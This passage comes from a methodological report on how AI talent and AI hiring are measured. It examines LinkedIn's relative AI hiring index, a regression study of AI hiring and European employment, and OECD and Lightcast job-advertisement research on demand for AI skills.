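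Interface's results are only partly independent of LinkedIn's because Interface uses data from Revelio. According to Amanzadeh and colleagues, Revelio gathers this data from public LinkedIn profiles and other sources. Both datasets are therefore likely to miss specialists with no online profile, and late profile updates can cause errors in both. However, Interface classifies AI workers by its own method, and Revelio adjusts its data for under-represented jobs and places. When the two sets of results agree, a finding is less likely to depend on LinkedIn's definition of AI talent, but people without profiles may still move differently from people with them.

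The language model used for the classification also makes errors. It agreed with human judgement on 80 of 100 test profiles, but because the test was small, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 71% to 87%. Errors that affect both years equally should partly cancel out in comparisons over time, but changes of one or two percentage points still call for caution.

For France, interface also cites visa records, which do not depend on online profiles. Provisional government figures show that visas for salaried workers fell by 15.9% in 2025. The share of France's AI workforce trained in India or China also fell over roughly the same period, according to interface. The visa figures support this finding, but they don't show how many AI specialists stayed away, because they cover all salaried occupations and exclude EU citizens, who don't need a visa to work in France.

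## AI hiring and the demand for AI skills

OECD.AI's relative AI hiring index uses data on the jobs LinkedIn members start to compare growth in the hiring of AI specialists with growth in overall hiring. Most of the OECD's conclusions about the demand for AI skills come from job advertisements, which show what employers ask for but not whom they hire.

### From a new job to the hiring index

LinkedIn first calculates an overall hiring rate, which is the share of a country's members who start a job with a new employer and add it to their profile in the same period. If 20,000 of a country's 1 million members do this in a month, the rate is 2%. Under the definition in *LinkedIn data*, someone who starts a job in March but adds it in June does not count, and neither does someone promoted by their current employer.

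The AI hiring rate is the same calculation for members whom LinkedIn classifies as AI talent. It counts these members when they are hired, whatever kind of job they take, so a machine learning engineer who becomes a maths teacher still counts if LinkedIn classifies her as AI talent. An engineer who moves between AI companies also counts, although the number of people working in AI stays the same.

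The relative AI hiring index compares how the two rates have changed over a year:

index = (AI hiring rate now / a year ago) ÷ (overall hiring rate now / a year ago)

An index of 1.0 means that both rates grew equally fast, and 1.2 means that growth in AI hiring outpaced growth in overall hiring by 20%. But two very different labour markets can have the same index:

| | AI hiring rate | Overall hiring rate | Index |
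|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | Up 20% | Unchanged | 1.20/1.00 = 1.2 |
| Country B | Down 10% | Down 25% | 0.90/0.75 = 1.2 |

LinkedIn's AI hiring index can be the same for a country where AI specialists are finding more jobs and one where they are finding fewer but hiring of other workers has fallen even more. Because LinkedIn doesn't publish the number of hires, users of the index can't tell these two cases apart.

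It is also unclear what LinkedIn divides AI hires by. The most natural reading of the OECD's note is that the AI hiring rate is a share of AI talent, just as the overall rate is a share of all members. In that case, if AI specialists and AI hires both doubled in number, the AI hiring rate would not change, and the index could stay at 1.0 in a country whose AI workforce was growing quickly. Bertamini and colleagues instead treat the index as a comparison of the growth in AI hires with the growth in all hires, which would make it rise in such a country.

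### AI hiring in Europe since 2018

Bertamini and colleagues calculated the median of the index across 27 European countries for each year. Their figures include negative numbers, which a ratio of two hiring rates cannot produce. They describe the published index as a smoothed percentage change, so a value of 6.80 probably corresponds to a ratio of about 1.068 in the OECD's note. On that reading, the medians are:

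| Year | Median index | Approximate ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 3.30 | 1.033 |
| 2019 | 1.48 | 1.015 |
| 2020 | 3.43 | 1.034 |
| 2021 | −1.31 | 0.987 |
| 2022 | −4.93 | 0.951 |
| 2023 | −4.32 | 0.957 |
| 2024 | 6.80 | 1.068 |
| 2025 | 7.96 | 1.080 |

In the median country, AI hiring did worse than overall hiring from 2021 to 2023, then grew faster in 2024 and 2025. These are changes from the year before, so part of the later gains only made up for the earlier losses. In a country that matched the median every year, AI hiring relative to all hiring would have been about 10% below its 2020 level in 2023 and about 4% above it in 2025.

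The upturn began about 18 months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Bertamini and colleagues find it with both means and medians, and with different sets of countries. But the timing alone does not show that generative AI caused the upturn.

### Whether the index can show AI displacing workers

If AI were replacing workers, employment might grow more slowly where companies were hiring more AI specialists. Bertamini and colleagues looked for this effect by combining the index with employment figures from Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, for 24 European countries from 2019 to 2024. Their regression compared each country with its own average and removed changes common to all countries in a given year. It also controlled for AI talent migration, education levels and national AI policies.

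The coefficient was −0.47, so when a country's index was one standard deviation higher, its employment growth was 0.47 percentage points lower. In a country with 10 million workers, that would mean about 47,000 fewer additional jobs in a year. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.97 to +0.02, so it narrowly included zero.

Even a precise coefficient would not show that AI had displaced anyone. Bertamini and colleagues prove that it combines three influences:

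coefficient = [(γ − 1) × Cov(*H*, *g*) + δ × Var(*u*) + Cov(*u*, η)] / Var(*R*)

Here *R* is the index, *g* is employment growth and *H* is growth in total hiring. γ measures how strongly AI hiring moves with total hiring, and *u* is the growth in AI hiring that total hiring does not explain. δ is the effect of that unexplained growth on employment, which researchers must estimate to study displacement. η covers everything else that affects employment.

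The first term in the brackets reflects how AI hiring responds to booms and slumps. If AI hiring falls less than other hiring in a recession, as in country B, the index rises while employment falls. The regression would then produce a negative coefficient even if AI had replaced no workers. If AI hiring falls more than other hiring, the coefficient is biased upward.

The second term is the effect of AI hiring. The third reflects shocks that separately affect both AI hiring and employment. For example, higher energy prices might force factories to cut jobs and lead companies to hire AI specialists to reduce costs. AI hiring and job losses would then rise together, but energy prices would have caused both.

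A coefficient of −0.47 is consistent with any of these invented combinations:

| Booms and slumps | Effect of AI hiring | Common shocks | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.47 | 0 | −0.47 |
| −0.37 | 0 | −0.10 | −0.47 |
| −0.60 | +0.30 | −0.17 | −0.47 |

AI hiring reduces employment in the first row, has no effect in the second and increases it in the third. More years of data would not help determine which row is correct. Adding economic growth and unemployment to the regression barely changed the coefficient, but neither variable measures total hiring.

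If LinkedIn published total hiring, researchers could calculate γ and remove the bias from booms and slumps. The bias from common shocks would remain, because total hiring figures do not show why companies hired more AI specialists. Removing only the first bias could even make the estimate less accurate. Suppose AI hiring has no effect on employment, but booms and slumps add −0.30 to the estimate and common shocks add +0.25. The estimate would then be −0.05, close to the true value of zero. Without the first bias, it would be roughly +0.25.

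Publishing the counts would still make the index much easier to interpret. Bertamini and colleagues give an example from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare the answers of two AI models. Anthropic's Claude models fell from 34.6% to 16.4% of comparisons in the summer of 2024. The site's published records showed that newly added models accounted for 57% of the later comparisons. Claude's win rate barely changed once the researchers held the opponents and the mix of Claude models constant. Without the records, readers could have mistaken the fall in Claude's share for a loss of quality.

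### How fragile the European result is

The −0.47 figure depends heavily on a few countries. It weakens to −0.35 without Turkey and strengthens to −0.73 without Estonia. Estonia and Latvia both had index values more than four standard deviations above the average in 2019. Bertamini and colleagues estimate that their 24 countries provide only as much information as two to six equally influential ones.

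The study had too little information to reliably detect any but very large effects. Even if all 24 countries had influenced the result equally, the smallest effect it could reliably have detected was 0.70 percentage points, larger than the 0.47 it found. A result of zero would therefore not have been good evidence that AI did not harm employment.

A second dataset, covering 26 countries from 2021 to 2025, also showed a negative association, although a weaker one. It disappeared when Bertamini and colleagues left out 2021, which is a problematic year because Eurostat had redesigned its labour force survey and employment was recovering from the pandemic. However, leaving out 2021 hardly changed the result in the older data, where the coefficient was still −0.45.

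Another check used yearly changes in AI talent concentration, which does not depend on total hiring. It had a 90% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original one, but the estimate was close to zero (+0.02). This is better evidence against the original association than the other checks provide, though it still comes from LinkedIn's data.

Another test was whether employment grew more slowly in occupations whose tasks AI could perform. When the hiring index was higher, employment in these occupations tended to grow more slowly than in others in the same country, but most estimates were too imprecise to rule out chance. Overall, employment grew fastest in the occupations most exposed to AI, both before generative AI and from 2023 to 2025.

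Bertamini and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis has limits. Total employment can stay the same while some workers lose jobs and others gain them, and AI could reduce wages or working hours without changing the number of workers. They also define displacement in their model as an effect that occurs while total hiring stays constant. If AI led companies to hire fewer people overall, that would count as part of the first bias, not as displacement.

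### Differences between downloads

The two datasets used different downloads of the hiring index, and the downloads differ substantially. Across the 208 country-year pairs that appear in both, their correlation is only 0.447, which means either download accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the other.

| | Older download | Newer download |
|---|---|---|
| Average index | 15.24 | 1.67 |
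| Standard deviation | 13.22 | 7.72 |
| Positive values, out of 208 | 200 | 119 |

Taken at face value, the older download shows AI hiring growing about 15% faster than overall hiring in an average year, while the newer one shows a difference of less than 2%. In at least 81 cases, one download shows AI hiring outpacing overall hiring and the other does not. The regression figure of −0.47 comes from the older download and the European medians come from the newer one, so the medians do not describe the data used in the regression.

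LinkedIn may have changed its list of AI skills or its smoothing method, but Bertamini and colleagues found no published explanation. The rise in 2024 appears in both downloads, so it is more reliable than the index's exact level. Users of the index should record the download date and keep a copy of the file.

### Hires and vacancies

A hire is a job that someone has started, while a vacancy is one that an employer wants to fill. The two can move in opposite directions. If companies advertise 1,000 AI jobs but can fill only 400, vacancy data will show strong demand while LinkedIn records few hires. Companies that recruit through personal contacts add hires without advertising vacancies.

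Another difference is that LinkedIn classifies AI work by the profile of the person hired, while vacancy studies classify it by the skills named in the advertisement. A data scientist who takes a general analyst's job may count as an AI hire in LinkedIn's data even if the employer never asked for AI skills.

LISER's *How AI reshapes skill demand in European firms* (2026), a brief from a research institute in Luxembourg, examined more than 75 million job advertisements in Belgium, France, Germany and Luxembourg. It found that vacancies requiring AI skills rose by 29% between 2018 and 2023. LinkedIn's median index for Europe was negative from 2021 to 2023. This does not contradict LISER's finding, because AI vacancies can increase while AI hiring grows more slowly than hiring overall, especially if employers struggle to find suitable people.

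OECD.AI has its own series of vacancy data from Adzuna, a job search site. According to the methodological note *Adzuna data*, OECD.AI processes about 125,000 advertisements a week from 16 countries, including the United States, India, Germany and Brazil. Software matches the text of each advertisement with up to ten Wikipedia articles representing skills, which makes advertisements in different languages comparable. The software then sorts these skills into 16 categories, including AI, and smooths the results over three months.

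The series covers only IT occupations, though it can include companies in any industry. This is a serious gap, because Lightcast's *Four Takeaways from the 2026 Stanford AI Index* (2026) reports that most AI job advertisements are for roles outside IT. The OECD also warns that advertisements show "residual" rather than total demand. For example, a bank that already employs all the AI specialists it needs has no reason to advertise for more.

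### What the OECD has learned from job advertisements

The OECD's main studies of demand for AI skills do not use LinkedIn data to measure that demand. *Skills in the AI Age* uses job advertisements collected by Lightcast to identify the skills employers want, and LinkedIn data for talent migration and the growth of India's AI talent. A mistake in LinkedIn's definition of AI talent would not affect its findings on demand. The workforce estimate in *The supply, demand and characteristics of the AI workforce across OECD countries* does not use LinkedIn data either.

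An early OECD study, *Demand for AI skills in jobs*, found that advertisements for AI-related jobs were increasing in Canada, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. *Emerging trends in AI skill demand across 14 OECD countries* (Borgonovi, Calvino and colleagues, 2023) extended the analysis to 14 countries between 2019 and 2022. Demand grew quickly, but AI vacancies made up less than 1% of all advertisements. Most were in information technology and professional services, and machine learning skills were the most sought after.

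Lightcast, which supplied the data, put the average growth in demand at 33%. AI vacancies can still be rare after such growth, since a share that rises by a third from 0.6% reaches only 0.8%. Borgonovi and colleagues found that the companies advertising the most AI jobs in the United States were more likely than others to want technical experts who also had leadership and problem-solving skills.

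The figure of less than 1% is out of date, at least for the United States. Lightcast reports that 2.5% of US job advertisements now mention AI skills, up 55% in a year and 72% since 2022. These growth rates imply shares of about 1.5% in 2022 and 1.6% a year before the latest figure, so most of the increase since 2022 came in the last year. Some of the increase may reflect demand for people who can use AI tools rather than build them, since the broad skill category "Artificial Intelligence" nearly doubled over the same year.

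### Skills in jobs exposed to AI

Most people who work with AI do not need to know how to build it. *Artificial intelligence and the changing demand for skills in the labour market* (Green, 2024) uses Lightcast job advertisements from ten OECD countries to study what employers want from these workers. It relies on an existing measure of how closely advances in AI overlap with the abilities each occupation requires. By this measure, budget analysts and actuaries are highly exposed to AI, while dancers and fitness trainers are not.

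About a third of vacancies were in occupations highly exposed to AI. Of these, 72% listed at least one management skill, such as project management, and 67% listed a business skill, such as accounting or administration. The share listing at least one cognitive skill rose by eight percentage points over roughly a decade, as did the shares for emotional and digital skills. But demand changed similarly in occupations with little exposure to AI, so these increases are weak evidence that AI affected demand.

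Green therefore also compared workplaces in the same industry and local labour market that differed in their initial exposure to AI, and found the opposite result. At workplaces with exposure one standard deviation higher, the share of vacancies listing management, business, cognitive or digital skills fell by more than three percentage points relative to similar workplaces. This effect is small for such a large difference in exposure, which Green compares to the gap between a nail salon and a law office staffed mostly by secretaries and clerks.

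Workplaces more exposed to AI also advertised about 3% more jobs on average, mainly in occupations with little exposure. Green's comparison is better suited than the overall trends to finding an effect of AI, but it measures what AI could do in a job, not whether the employer used it. Its data also end in 2022, before generative AI had spread widely.

### Newer OECD studies

Later work has not fully closed that gap. In the 2025 paper *Digital and AI skills in health occupations*, Manca and Eslava analysed nearly 55.5 million job advertisements from Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States, but their data ended in 2023. Employers' emerging priorities in health care included telehealth, cybersecurity and health information management, which are mostly digital rather than specialist AI skills.

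The OECD's *Economic Outlook 2026* (2026), published in June, has more recent figures. Over the year to April 2026, vacancies increased more in the industries most exposed to AI than in other industries in most countries with data, but not in the United States. The OECD saw no signs of "widespread labour displacement" at the industry level. Fortune (2026) presented this as a finding that AI "is not killing jobs", which is a stronger claim. The exposed group includes all of finance, real estate and professional services, so growth in some occupations could hide losses in others. The figures also cover all vacancies in these industries, so they do not measure demand for AI skills.

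Employer surveys provide more direct evidence on whether AI is displacing workers than LinkedIn's hiring index, which contains no information about why companies hire or dismiss people. In 2026, the OECD surveyed more than 8,000 employers and 22,000 workers. The results, published in the OECD's *The employment impact of AI*, cover 14 countries and do not point to widespread job losses caused by AI. Few companies said that AI had played a major role in job cuts, although the risk appeared greater for low-skilled workers, people early in their careers and employees of large companies. Employers may not know, or may not want to admit, how far AI influenced their decisions.
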